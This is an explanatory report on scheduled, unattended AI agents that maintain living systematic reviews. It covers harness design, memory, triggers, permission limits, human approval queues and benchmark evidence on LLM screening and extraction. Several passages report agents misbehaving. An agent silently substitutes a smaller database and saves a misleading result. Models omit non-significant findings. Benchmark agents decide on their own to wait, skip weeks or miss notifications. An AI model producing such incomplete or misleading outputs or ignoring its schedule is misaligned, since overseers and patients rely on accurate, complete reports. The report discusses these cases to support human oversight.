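# Scheduled AI agents that keep research up to date: escalation, handoffs and human oversight

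## What a scheduled research agent is and how one run works

A scheduled research agent is software, built around a large language model, that starts by itself at set times, looks for new evidence on a question and updates a stored body of research. Usually nobody watches while it works. Several AI companies released products of this general kind in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a test version of scheduled runs on its hosted agent service in June, according to @IT's *「AIエージェント基盤の構築は色々大変」 Claude Managed Agentsはどう進化しているのか* (2026). OpenAI followed in September with "dots", which Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, describes as agents that read a user's connected apps in the background and look for ways to help. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from that November, attributes the new interest to better judgment in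 recent models and falling prices. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one coding benchmark with long tasks. This is a seller's account of its own models on programming work, so it is weak evidence about tasks like literature reviews.

The word "agent" has a fairly exact meaning in this field. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system in which a model repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes what happened. A system that gives clever answers without this loop isn't an agent under this definition.

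A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, starts the model, gives it tools and memory, carries out actions such as searching a database or saving a file, and feeds the results back. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) points out that a harness has built-in assumptions about what the model can't do alone. Those assumptions can become outdated when the model changes. *The Agentic Runtime*, a newsletter article, retells a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so engineers made the harness clear that text periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the clearing was no longer needed. A research system meant to last for years will go through several models, and someone needs to recheck the harness at each change.

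### How it differs from a chatbot, a script and a very long job

A chatbot responds only after a person writes to it, and that same person reads the answer and has a chance to catch mistakes.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that the information these agents keep distinguishes them more than their timetable does. An agent that runs once a day belongs to the class if its behaviour depends on information it stored earlier, but one that runs continuously doesn't if it erases everything between requests. The survey sets three tests: the agent keeps an identity across restarts, owns lasting information that it can change, and uses that information in later actions.

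For decades, programmers have used cron jobs, which are scripts that run on a schedule. A cron job might query a medical database every Monday and save the results. It runs the same commands each time and will probably stop with an error if the database changes its format. A scheduled agent can also start at a set time, but *The Agentic Runtime* points out that it tries another approach when it meets an unexpected error, instead of halting as a script would. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes one version of such an agent as a saved prompt, with code repositories and connections to other services, plus one or more triggers. A trigger starts the work and can be a fixed time, an outside event, or a wake-up the agent set for itself.

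This is useful but also a bit worrying. When the script halts, somebody can notice the missing result, but an agent that can't reach its usual database may search a smaller one, find fewer papers, and save a result that looks as if little was published that week.

Agents that work for a day or more on a single task, like scheduled agents, have more work than a model can hold in view at once. Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that even a context window (the text a model can take in at one time) of a million tokens, or word fragments, fills up, and that performance gets worse well before it is full. So the work has to pass through several sessions, which Osmani, borrowing from Anthropic, compares to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. A single long task does end, though, and whoever ordered it can inspect the product before using it. A scheduled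 research agent never delivers a final product, and what it saves this week becomes part of what it reads next week.

### A standing review as an example

Suppose agents maintain a standing review of how well a certain drug works for a certain condition. Their research record, meaning everything they keep current, holds 200 claims based on 300 papers. It also includes judgments about how far to trust those papers and the questions still open. Once a week, the agents search the literature and find 50 new papers. About 5 are relevant, and from them the agents propose about 12 changes to the record. There are more changes than relevant papers because one good trial can affect several claims.

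The lead agent is responsible for the task, divides it up and combines the results. It has three specialist agents, each with its own instructions, tools or model. One screens the 50 papers for those that bear on the question, one analyzes the numbers, and one checks whether cited passages support the claims. A handoff transfers a task or its results, along with any accompanying information. The lead agent makes a handoff when it passes the 50 papers to the screening agent, and the screening agent makes another when it returns the 5 relevant ones. Escalation instead passes on a decision, to a more capable or more authoritative agent or to a person. For example, if two trials contradict each other and the lead agent can't settle which to believe, it might escalate the question to the editor.

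The editor is the only person involved and has two hours a week for the work. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or body to be answerable for what each agent does and for the limits placed on it. Here that is the editor, who can approve a change, reject it, or stop the agents altogether.

If the editor spends the full two hours on the 12 changes, each gets ten minutes, which is enough to open a paper and check a figure. Two hours is too short to repeat the search, because each of the 50 papers would get less than two and a half minutes. Over a year the agents will go through about 2,600 papers and propose more than 600 changes to a record that began with 200 claims.

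Even this modest arrangement goes beyond much current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, with coding the main exception. Where companies did chain agents together, one agent usually passed the whole original context to the next, and only one was active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, and less than in the review, where the lead agent must combine what three specialists return.

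### One run from event to sleep

An always-on agent is inactive most of the time, according to Anthropic's guide. It wakes for a stretch of work, called a run, and then sleeps again. A run starts with the event that wakes the agent and ends when its results are saved.

Suppose the review's run starts at 6 a.m. on Monday. A timer adds an event to a list to show that the weekly search is due. The harness picks up the event and opens a session, the transcript that will hold every message and tool call of the run. The model starts with no knowledge of last week. According to @IT, a session on Anthropic's service begins with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent builds up disappears when the session ends unless something stores it elsewhere.

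The harness next loads the stored state, which for the review includes the standing instructions, the 200 claims, the date of the last search, the open questions, and the editor's decisions since the previous run. It can't load all 300 papers at once, because at roughly 10,000 tokens each they would come to three million tokens, well over the limit of a million-token context window. The agents have to fetch the papers they need, so the loaded material must include a way to identify them.

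The lead agent then plans and runs the search, checks the results and perhaps adjusts the search terms. It hands the 50 papers to the screening agent, sends the numbers from the 5 relevant ones to the statistics agent, drafts the changes, and has the source checker compare each draft with the source passage it is based on. Each agent repeats its own loop of planning, acting and observing, so a single run may contain hundreds of small steps.

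Next, the agent saves what later runs will need. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for another hosting service, lists what survives when an agent goes to sleep: stored state, database entries, schedules and checkpoints. Anything held only in working memory is lost, including unfinished requests and timers that weren't written to storage. If the screening agent worked out why 45 papers were irrelevant but saved only the 5 it kept, it can't tell next week whether it has already rejected a paper or never seen it.

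The transcript also needs to be stored separately from the program doing the work. *The Agentic Runtime* reports that an early version of Anthropic's service kept the log, the harness and the space where the agent's code ran in one container, so when the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic later separated them. AI Engineer's (2026) notes on an Anthropic talk about ten-hour runs state the rule that the session has to outlive the process doing the work. If a run of the review crashes halfway through the statistics, it can then resume without starting over.

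After saving, the agent sleeps. It uses no tokens until the next event. The editor may not look at the results until Wednesday.

### The five parts and what breaks without each

Anthropic's guide lists five parts that surround the loop in an always-on agent: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Imagining the agent without each part is the easiest way to see what that part is for.

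Anthropic recommends putting events into an inbox, a durable list that is usually a database table, from which a separate worker takes them. The inbox tracks the status of each event and gives the system a place to discard duplicates. Without it, every source of events calls the agent directly. If the weekly timer fires just as a journal's alert arrives about a retracted paper, two runs start, load the same record and revise the same claim, and whichever saves last may overwrite the other's work. A crash at the wrong moment can also lose an event, so the retraction never reaches the record.

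Duplicates are common at scale. *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*, by the email-security company Abnormal AI, reports about 1.04 million duplicate attempts to start an investigation over 60 days in autumn 2026, or around 17,000 a day. Each attempt reused a finished result. There are so many because one email can go to many recipients. Literature reviews also get duplicates, when the same trial appears as a conference abstract, a preprint and a journal article. These are harder to merge than copies of an email because the numbers sometimes change between versions.

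Without timers, an agent can only react. It can't start a search every Monday or return to a trial in March, when its results are due. Letting the agent schedule its own next run can also fail. *Building Autonomous Agent Infrastructure* (2026), an operator's account of running such a system, describes an agent that kept planning its next task without ever creating the calendar entry for it, until the human working with it complained by email. A run that never starts produces no error message, so at least the weekly schedule should be set in the harness, where it doesn't depend on the model creating each entry.

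Without memory, an agent that reviews the same medical question every Monday would start from scratch each time. It could still search and summarise, but it couldn't tell new evidence from old, and it would have no record that the editor turned down the same change a month ago. Storing everything may not solve this, because a later run has to find what matters among the stored material. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) says that the model must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

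Permissions determine what the agent can reach and change. A person at the keyboard can refuse a bad step as it comes up. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports Anthropic's reasoning that nobody can count on a person checking each step of unattended work, so "the limits have to be built into the system itself." In practice this means a list of permitted internet addresses, passwords stored outside the space where the agent's code runs, and a log of every tool call. The review's agents need to reach literature databases and trial registries. They don't need to send email or publish anything, but without limits on their permissions, an agent that misreads a paper could do either.

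The last part is the outbox, which delivers finished work to a person. Without one, the 12 proposed changes might sit in a folder that the editor never opens, or the agent might apply them directly. *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), by the vendor PromptQL, recommends that the agent put a proposal in a queue and stop there, and that a separate program carry out the action once a person approves it. A model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt not to publish, but an agent with no means of publishing can't do it by accident.

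### Why an empty room changes the problem

Even with all five parts in place, the editor sees only what comes out of the outbox. The agents also save search notes, reasons for excluding papers, and remarks for next time. Suppose that in week one the screening agent wrongly notes that a new trial is a duplicate of an older one. The mistake doesn't appear among the 12 proposed changes, because an exclusion isn't a change. In week two the lead agent loads the note, treats it as fact, and skips a follow-up paper from the same trial. By week five the record may rate a claim as well supported partly because the agents left out the evidence against it.

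A mistake in an agent's saved notes can mislead it later. РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*, a Ukrainian news report on Anthropic's memory research, describes a low-stakes case in which Claude, playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, saved the wrong coordinates for a building it needed. It then kept wandering around the area and returning to the start of the route. It found the mistake only when it compared its notes with the full transcript of the earlier game between sessions. When several agents share one memory, a mistake can also spread from one agent to the others. Diário de Notícias' *O teu agente sonha?*, an opinion piece, imagines an agent that records a one-off commercial exception as a rule, which other agents apply to every customer the next day.

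Ding and colleagues observe that when an agent forgets everything between tasks, its safety depends mostly on whether the instructions are clean and the actions authorised within a single episode. An agent that keeps what it learns can meet both conditions and still produce a wrong result because of something harmful it stored in an earlier episode.

The editor's limited time makes this worse. A bad change is easiest to catch in the week it appears, when it is one of 12 and the editor can spend ten minutes on it. If the editor misses it, it becomes one of 200 claims that every later run starts from. Rereading all 200 at the same pace would take more than 33 hours, or about 17 weeks of the editor's available time, and the agents would still propose 12 more changes every week.

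## Which parts of research upkeep to give to agents

Medical researchers were keeping reviews continuously up to date before they had agents to help. A systematic review gathers all the evidence on one question by a method that others can repeat. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* cites average durations of 61 and 67 weeks for such reviews. More than a year often passes between the search and publication, according to *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026), so a review can be out of date on the day it appears. In a living systematic review, researchers try to avoid this by continuing to search after publication and adding new studies as they come out.

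Research upkeep has six stages: searching the databases, screening the results for relevance, extracting data from the remaining papers, judging how far to trust each study, combining the findings (the synthesis) and publishing the update. In the standing drug review, screening cuts the week's 50 papers to about 5.

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces health reviews, piloted the practice. In *Results from the evaluation of the pilot living systematic reviews*, Millard, Synnot and colleagues followed six teams from September 2017 to August 2018. The teams screened between 3 and 300 citations a month, and each review took its authors between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month. The agents in the example go through more than 200 papers a month, towards the top of the pilot's screening range, and the editor has less than nine hours a month.

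The amount of new evidence varied widely between teams. The team reviewing delayed antibiotics for respiratory infections issued ten status updates and found no new studies, while the Zika team found 96 in about half a year. Only one team republished its full review during the pilot. Participants were enthusiastic, but at the end they still worried about the continuing workload and how to publish updates. These teams had already chosen to run a living review, so the burden may well feel heavier to other teams.

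### Where researchers have tried automation

*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* is a living review whose first search ran to April 2025. It found 24 studies that used 34 tools in total. Eighteen tools served searching and screening, 20 served data extraction and quality judgments, and 10 served synthesis, with some counted at several stages. Only one, RobotReviewer LIVE, handled publication. The review classes 22 of the 34 as semiautomated, meaning that a person still checks or decides at critical points.

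An older count is even more lopsided. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* covers 123 papers that PubMed listed by November 2022, of which 89 dealt with screening records and only 2 with synthesis. One likely reason is that screening is easy to test, since researchers can compare a tool's choices with those in a finished review. They have no similar reference for checking whether a conclusion is worded with the right amount of caution.

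Nine of the 24 studies reported recall, the share of relevant papers that a tool keeps, and the mean was 96.24%. That figure is rough because it is a simple average over very different tools and topics, and it includes a study of data extraction. Precision, the share of kept papers that are relevant, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, a person would have to go through 500 kept papers to find a relevant one.

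### Searching and screening

Repeating a search hardly needs an agent. The Zika team had scripts that searched three databases every day and removed duplicates. A fixed query also lets anyone reproduce the search. An agent is more useful for noticing that researchers have started to call the drug by another name, and for suggesting that the editor add the new name to the query.

Letting a model list papers from memory would be a mistake. In interviews for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025), eight researchers who use language models for literature reviews complained of invented papers and wrong citations. One of them pasted titles into Google Scholar to see if the papers existed. Eight interviews can't show how common the problem is, but an easy remedy is to accept only papers that come with a database record.

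The most striking screening results come from otto-SR, a system in which one language model screens papers and another extracts data. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues describe it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a June 2025 preprint that they later revised. They tested screening on 32,357 citations from five finished reviews, using the original reviewers' final decisions as the answer key. otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant papers, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. otto-SR correctly rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant papers, nearly the same as the researchers' 98.1%.

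The drug review gets about 260 relevant papers a year. At otto-SR's rate, the screening agent would miss about 9 of them, compared with about 48 at the human rate. The agent would also wrongly keep about one irrelevant paper a week, which adds little work. These estimates assume that the drug review resembles the five test reviews, which the editor can check only by trying the agent on papers that people have already sorted.

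Other tests show worse results, and the choice of model matters a lot. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews. Working from titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found between 90% and 100% of the eligible studies, but Qwen 2.5 found only 77% to 89%. Qwen also reduced the workload the most, as one would expect from a model that excludes too many studies.

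In a blinded two-year evaluation, *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, the AI systems erred in the opposite direction. When screening full texts, they kept at least 99% of the relevant papers but rejected only 6% to 22% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers had deliberately tuned them this way. Keeping irrelevant papers is safer than losing relevant ones, but it leaves people with nearly as much to read as before.

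*Validation of an Agentic Large Language Model (LLM) System* (Liu, Campden and colleagues, May 2026) presents a living review of cancer trials. Most of its authors work for Oncoscope-AI, the company behind the system. The system's agents, which use four commercial models, annotated 61,069 publications in about 34 hours; trained people would have needed an estimated 763 hours. Sensitivity ranged from 93.86% to 99.58%.

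According to the abstract, the system outperforms human experts. But the company used human results as the answer key, so the system could not have scored higher than the humans. The reported false negative rates, all below 1%, are also hard to reconcile with a sensitivity of 93.86%, which would normally mean that the system missed about 6% of what it should have found. The system may well be as fast as reported, but showing that it outperforms experts would require a different test.

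### Extracting data and judging studies

Cao and colleagues tested data extraction on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each answer settled possible disagreements between otto-SR and the original review. otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the human researchers 79.7%.

The two-year evaluation covered 51,352 data points and counted wrong entries separately from missing ones. Accuracy was 98% to 100% and completeness was 85% to 98%, so the systems left numbers out more often than they copied them wrongly. They left out more when a study had many subgroups, a lot of data, or findings that weren't statistically significant.

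That last pattern is a problem for a drug review. If agents tend to skip results that show no clear effect, the drug will look better than it is. The source checker in the example wouldn't catch these omissions, because it checks only the claims in the draft. Someone would have to give the agent a list of outcomes that every trial should report and have it account for each one.

Judging a study's quality mostly means assessing its risk of bias, for example whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether many patients dropped out. The revised otto-SR preprint added a test of this on 345 studies. Otto-SR's agreement scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.98 using the standard checklist for randomised trials, 0.95 using one for observational studies, and 0.74 using one for studies of diagnostic tests. The difficulty seems to depend on the type of study, and a review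 that covers only drug trials is in the easier category.

Review teams are more cautious in practice. *Living Literature Reviews*, prepared for a November 2026 conference by Hewson, Zile and colleagues at the consultancy Adelphi Values, covers seven published living reviews. People judged the risk of bias by hand in all seven and also extracted the data that way in most. The sample is small and some of the reviews are several years old, so the manual work may reflect when the teams set up their methods more than a considered decision against agents.

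### Synthesis and publication

Synthesis includes calculation and writing. Calculation is easier to automate and doesn't require a language model. The Zika team had a script that redrew its tables and figures whenever the data changed. An ordinary statistics program always gives the same answer for the same numbers, so the statistics agent in the drug review should run one instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

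There is much less evidence about writing. The two-year evaluation tested nine AI-written summaries of results tables, and raters judged all but one of them good or medium. The summary of the largest table, which covered 100 studies, had 0.2 errors per study, or about 20 errors in total.

The closest thing to a test of the whole process is otto-SR's update of 12 Cochrane reviews, a complete issue of Cochrane's journal. The update covered 146,276 citations and, according to Cao's May 2026 conference abstract, took two days and replaced roughly 12 years of one person's work. Across the 12 reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new analyses, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

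In a quarter of the reviews, the update changed whether a result counted as significant. If those changes are right, readers had been relying on outdated conclusions, which is a strong argument for faster updating. But any wrong changes are the kind of error that can alter treatment.

*The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* includes one tool for publication, and there is almost nothing else to report on this stage. Publishing was one of the main complaints in Cochrane's pilot, partly because of the journals' own procedures, which a model that drafts faster won't change.

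### Can agents update a review by themselves?

The first version of the otto-SR abstract made the boldest claim, that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance." Price (2025) reproduces that version in *Research Article (preprint)*, a library news post.

The revised abstract contains neither "autonomously" nor "superhuman". Cao's conference abstract kept "superhuman performance" but not "autonomously". The revised abstract also states that two people reviewed every discrepancy in the Cochrane updates and that the new analyses used data people had verified. The updates are therefore good evidence for agents working with human checkers, but they can't show what would have happened without the checkers.

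otto-SR has other limits. Its web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, shows that users upload the list of citations, so someone has to do the search outside the tool. The page also warns against using the preprint to guide clinical practice. *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page for health librarians, reports that the developers hadn't released the tool to the public as of 2026. There doesn't seem to be a peer-reviewed version or an independent replication yet, and replication would be difficult without access to the tool.

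The test also covered only one update per review, starting from a version written by people. A weekly system would soon be working from its own earlier output.

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for evidence reviews, took a joint position on the use of AI in those reviews. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They remain responsible for the result, including the decision to use AI, and humans must oversee its use. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests judgments, with its name, version and date of use.

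The statement supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), which divides duties among authors, tool developers, publishers and others. Several people signed both documents, so the endorsement isn't independent.

Flemyng and colleagues still suggest using AI as a second screener, noting that a single person screening abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They ask authors to consider who will use the review and how much error those users can tolerate, but they don't say that a person must check every decision, which leaves "human oversight" rather vague.

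The disagreement is narrower than the first otto-SR abstract suggested. Cao and colleagues make a fairly good case that the human baseline is poor, and anyone who defends manual screening has to account for the papers it missed. But the four organisations insist that someone must answer for the errors that remain, and a lower error rate doesn't settle who that is. The two-year evaluation also found high accuracy, but its conclusion is closer to theirs. It describes AI as a very strong aid to experts "but not yet as an independent agent."

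A Cochrane trial may provide better evidence. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (Gartlehner) describes a plan to compare human, semi-automated and fully automated work in 10 to 15 real review updates. A screening tool will be dropped if its sensitivity is below 80% or if the upper end of its confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the limits are 90% and 98%. The researchers will also repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to check whether the answers stay the same, which matters a good deal for an agent that runs every week.

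otto-SR reached the shortlist of nine tools, but Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the two institutions he lists, has invested in Nested Knowledge. Cochrane planned to have results in the latter part of 2026. They will cover only screening and data extraction, so the trial won't say whether agents can judge quality, draw conclusions or publish.

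### Sorting the stages

When deciding which stages to hand over, the editor should consider not only accuracy scores but also how easily someone can check the output, whether someone can undo it, and whom a mistake would harm. An agent can do a task alone if the output is easy to check and undo and a mistake would mostly waste some of the project's time. Otherwise a person should make the decision, although an agent can often prepare it.

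For the drug review, the answers look roughly like this:

| Stage | Checking | Undoing | Harm from a mistake | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Cheap: rerun the saved query | Easy: search the same dates again | Indirect, through missing papers | A script; an agent suggests new terms |
| Screening | Cheap for the 5 kept papers, less so for the 45 rejected | Easy if the agent saves every rejection | Indirect, through missing papers | An agent that keeps doubtful papers |
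| Data extraction | Cheap for wrong numbers, harder for missing ones | Easy if old values stay on file | Patients, if the number affects a conclusion | An agent, then the source checker |
| Judging quality | Expensive: someone must read the methods | Possible, but several claims may depend on it | Patients, if a poor trial gets too much weight | An agent proposes; the editor decides |
| Synthesis | Cheap for calculations, expensive for wording | Easy before publication | Patients and their doctors | A program calculates, an agent drafts, the editor approves |
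| Publishing | Cheap: read the final version | Only partly | Patients and their doctors | The editor |

The answers depend on the subject. Agents could do more in a review of reading habits, and should probably do less in one about drug doses for newborn babies.

Screening is the hardest task to assign to either the agent or the editor. If the editor spent one minute on each of the 45 rejected abstracts, that would take more than a third of the week's two hours. Having the agent keep anything doubtful would take less of the editor's time, because a few extra papers mostly use computing time. A second model could also screen the same 50 papers, and a paper would go through if either model kept it. This reduces the risk of losing a paper but doesn't remove it, because both models may miss the same one.

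Test scores for quality judgments look better than the answers in the table. An agent that scores 0.98 for agreement with human reviewers could perhaps make these judgments alone. If the editor checks them and reading a trial's methods takes half an hour, all 5 papers would take two and a half hours, which is more time than the editor has for everything. The agent should therefore answer each checklist item and quote the passage it relied on, so the editor can concentrate on the judgments that would change a claim.

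Publishing stays with the editor even though it involves the least work. The editor can withdraw a wrong claim, but a doctor may already have changed a prescription because of it. An agent can still prepare the new version and list all its changes from the old one.

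## When the agents should run

The drug review's agents start on a weekly timer. A run could also start from an outside event, a wake-up the agent sets for itself, or a small program the agent writes to check for changes.

### What each trigger costs and misses

Agents on a fixed timetable run once per interval whether or not anything has happened, and anything new has to wait for the next run. If papers appear evenly through the week, weekly runs leave a new paper unseen for 3.5 days on average. Daily runs reduce this to half a day but require seven times as many runs. Hourly runs would shorten the wait by less than another half day and add almost 8,400 runs a year. With about 5 relevant papers a week arriving at random, roughly half of the daily runs would find nothing relevant.

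A new paper waits an average of 3.5 days for the weekly Monday run, which isn't long for a medical review, and about two more if the editor doesn't look at the results until Wednesday. Daily runs would cut the total from 5.5 days to 3.5, but moving the weekly run to early Wednesday would do the same at no extra cost. The only good reason to stay with Monday is that it leaves two days to repeat a failed run.

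Failed runs matter more than whether the agents run on Monday or Wednesday. If each weekly run has a 5% chance of not happening, the agents miss an average of 2.6 runs a year. If every run searches only the previous seven days, the agents never see the papers from the missed weeks, about 130 a year, 13 of them relevant. If the next run instead searches from the date of the last successful search, those papers are only a week late.

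Agents triggered by outside events run only when there may be something to do. In the drug review, this kind of trigger is probably most useful for retractions, since one retracted trial can undermine several claims. But a retraction won't start a run if the journal sends no alerts, and a broken connection looks the same as a month with no retractions.

A wake-up that the agent sets itself works well for dates that aren't on the timetable, such as the March deadline for a trial's results. It uses very few resources, but it fails if the agent picks the wrong date or forgets to set one.

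The agent can write a watcher program, which is ordinary code that checks a source every half hour, say, and runs the model only when it finds a match. The checks don't use the model, so they cost almost nothing. But the program will miss anything its filter doesn't cover, such as papers that use a new name for the drug.

### What current products allow

ChatGPT's tasks first ran on a schedule, and OpenAI later let events trigger them. Tarre (2026) lists the limits as of June 2026 in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*. Users could have 3 to 15 active tasks, depending on their subscription, and each task could run at most once an hour. Webhooks, which are messages one service sends another when something happens, were not available. Tasks could also pause automatically if the user became inactive, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI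 personal assistant*.

ChatGPT added event triggers on 25 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). Engadget's *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* reports that paying users can start a task from activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. By late November, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free users could schedule a task to run up to once a day, while paying users were still limited to once an hour. Event-triggered tasks could run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day in total. A scheduled task can use up a user's allowance even when there is nothing to report.

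A weekly literature search fits easily within these limits, and a Gmail trigger could respond to a journal's retraction emails. But a task created inside a ChatGPT project can't open that project's files, so the review's 200 claims would have to be kept somewhere else. OpenAI also warns that inactive tasks may pause, but doesn't say after how many days. If the editor takes a month off, the search might stop without anyone noticing.

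GitHub, a code-hosting site, offers "agentic workflows", in which a text file contains the agent's instructions, triggers and limits. GitHub's *Scheduled Workflows* lists weekly research reports as one use. As of May 2026, the shortest interval between scheduled runs was five minutes, according to GitHub's *Triggers*, and events such as a new comment could also start a run.

Event triggers can cause loops because one agent's output may trigger another agent. If one agent starts three more and each of those does the same, the fifth round has 243 agents. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that, by default, a workflow can assign work to only one other agent and anything it posts through the standard output system doesn't trigger other workflows.

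Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes functions that an agent's code can call to schedule the agent to start work after a delay, on a certain date, or repeatedly.

### Three triggers over replayed weeks

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared triggers over much longer periods than earlier tests did. It replayed real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards on a simulated clock. An agent could see only what had been public at the simulated time, and the clock moved only while the agent waited. Every run had a spending limit.

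The agents used three triggers: a sleep tool that let the agent choose how long to wait, a watcher program that the agent wrote in Python, and a timetable with a baseline set by the researchers, which agents could add to but not change. Jin and colleagues tested eight fairly cheap models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and ran each combination three to six times.

The table shows the average score for each of the eight tasks across all eight models, calculated from the published results. A perfect score is 100. The tasks use different measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

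| Task | Simulated time | What the agent had to do | Sleep | Watcher | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news | 4 weeks | Warn of a sudden price move in a prediction market before it starts | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Forecasting | 31 days | Keep up-to-date probabilities for 60 questions | −7 | −3 | −20 |
| Resolution | 45 days | Notice from the news that a question is settled | 9 | 10 | 10 |
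| Popularity | 30 days | Pick Reddit posts that will attract many comments | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Daily digest | 30 days | Deliver ten popular posts from the day before | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| Price check | 14 days | Report three prices every hour | 68 | 88 | 85 |
| Web filings | 2 months | Enter company filings in a web form | 28 | 50 | 55 |
| Broker work | 14 days | Place protective orders and meet funding deadlines | 54 | 47 | 63 |

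The timetable did best on three of the four routine tasks at the bottom of the table, and the watcher narrowly beat it on the fourth, price checks. The sleep tool did badly on filings because agents sometimes skipped whole days. In one run of the daily digest, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. With a timetable, the harness would have woken it the next morning.

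However, a timetable doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the work. Another agent started on schedule but decided by itself to wait for more comments, and missed its notifications.

The comparison also favours the timetable somewhat, because the researchers knew that a daily digest needs a daily run and set the baseline's schedule to match, while agents with the other triggers had to work out the timing themselves. The evidence is still useful for a literature review, where the editor also knows roughly how often to search.

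Watcher programs could be very cheap. On price checks, Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 100 with a watcher for about $5, compared with 98 on a timetable for about $19. Switching GPT-5.6 luna from a timetable to a watcher cut its cost from $7 to one cent, but also lowered its average score from 99 to 74. The saving wasn't worth missing a quarter of the reports.

Agents were better at picking an unusual moment with the sleep tool or the watcher. In one run, GPT-5.6 terra slept until 13:40 because US employment figures were due. It correctly predicted the direction of the market, which moved at 13:41. This kind of planning appeared in only four runs of the two GPT models, none of them on the timetable.

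### Why frequent checks hurt forecasting

On the forecasting task, agents on the timetable did clearly worse than agents with the sleep tool. Jin and colleagues found that the timetable agents woke most often and kept moving their estimates towards 0% or 100%. Many of these confident forecasts turned out to be wrong.

The scoring penalizes this heavily. The task uses the Brier score, which adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both yes and no, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% yes scores 0.18 if the answer is yes and 0.98 if it is no. At 90%, the scores are 0.02 and 1.62. Moving from 70% to 90% improves the score by 0.16 if the answer is yes and worsens it by 0.64 if it is no, so the move improves the expected score only if the true chance of yes is above 80%.

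The final result compares the agent's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the overall share of yes answers. The averages in the table are negative, so the typical agent did worse than this rule under every trigger.

Jin and colleagues don't establish what caused the drift. Perhaps the agents treated each new article about the same event as fresh evidence. The drug review has a similar weak point in its ratings of how far to trust each claim. If the agents reconsidered all 200 claims every week, they would have 10,400 chances a year to change a rating without a new study to justify it. They should search every week but change a rating only when a new paper, a correction or a retraction bears on the claim.

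### Bad habits and lucky runs

Agents often kept the first strategy they chose. On the popularity task, they picked a sleep interval at the start and barely changed it. In one run, Qwen 3.7 Plus woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while runs with six-hour intervals scored 38. Credit for a post fell to zero six hours after it appeared, so the agent could have seen from its instructions that 12 hours was too long. In another Qwen run, which used a timetable, the agent did nothing each time it woke.

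Jin and colleagues reduced this problem by starting three agents at once, accepting each day's output only from the one with the best results so far, and dropping the weaker ones early. Scores on the popularity task improved with both models they tried and under every trigger. However, the cost rose by about 60% on average, and the method didn't consistently help with breakout news. It also needs quick feedback. Reddit shows within a day whether a post became popular, but the review's screening agent gets no feedback that soon when it wrongly rejects a trial.

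The most important finding for anyone choosing a set-up is that differences between repeated runs of the same model and trigger were the largest source of variation in scores on all eight tasks. Jin and colleagues compared this source with the model, the trigger, and the combination of the two, using the five strongest models on each task.

An editor who tries two triggers once each and keeps the better one may just be choosing the luckier run. On web filings, for example, repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of 22 points, and even the average of three runs has a standard error of about 13 points.

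The timetable made results more predictable on several tasks. On price checks, the standard deviation was 5 points with the timetable and 28 with the sleep tool. This consistency is a strong reason to use the timetable for a review that has to work every week, even where the averages are close.

### Waiting without paying for it

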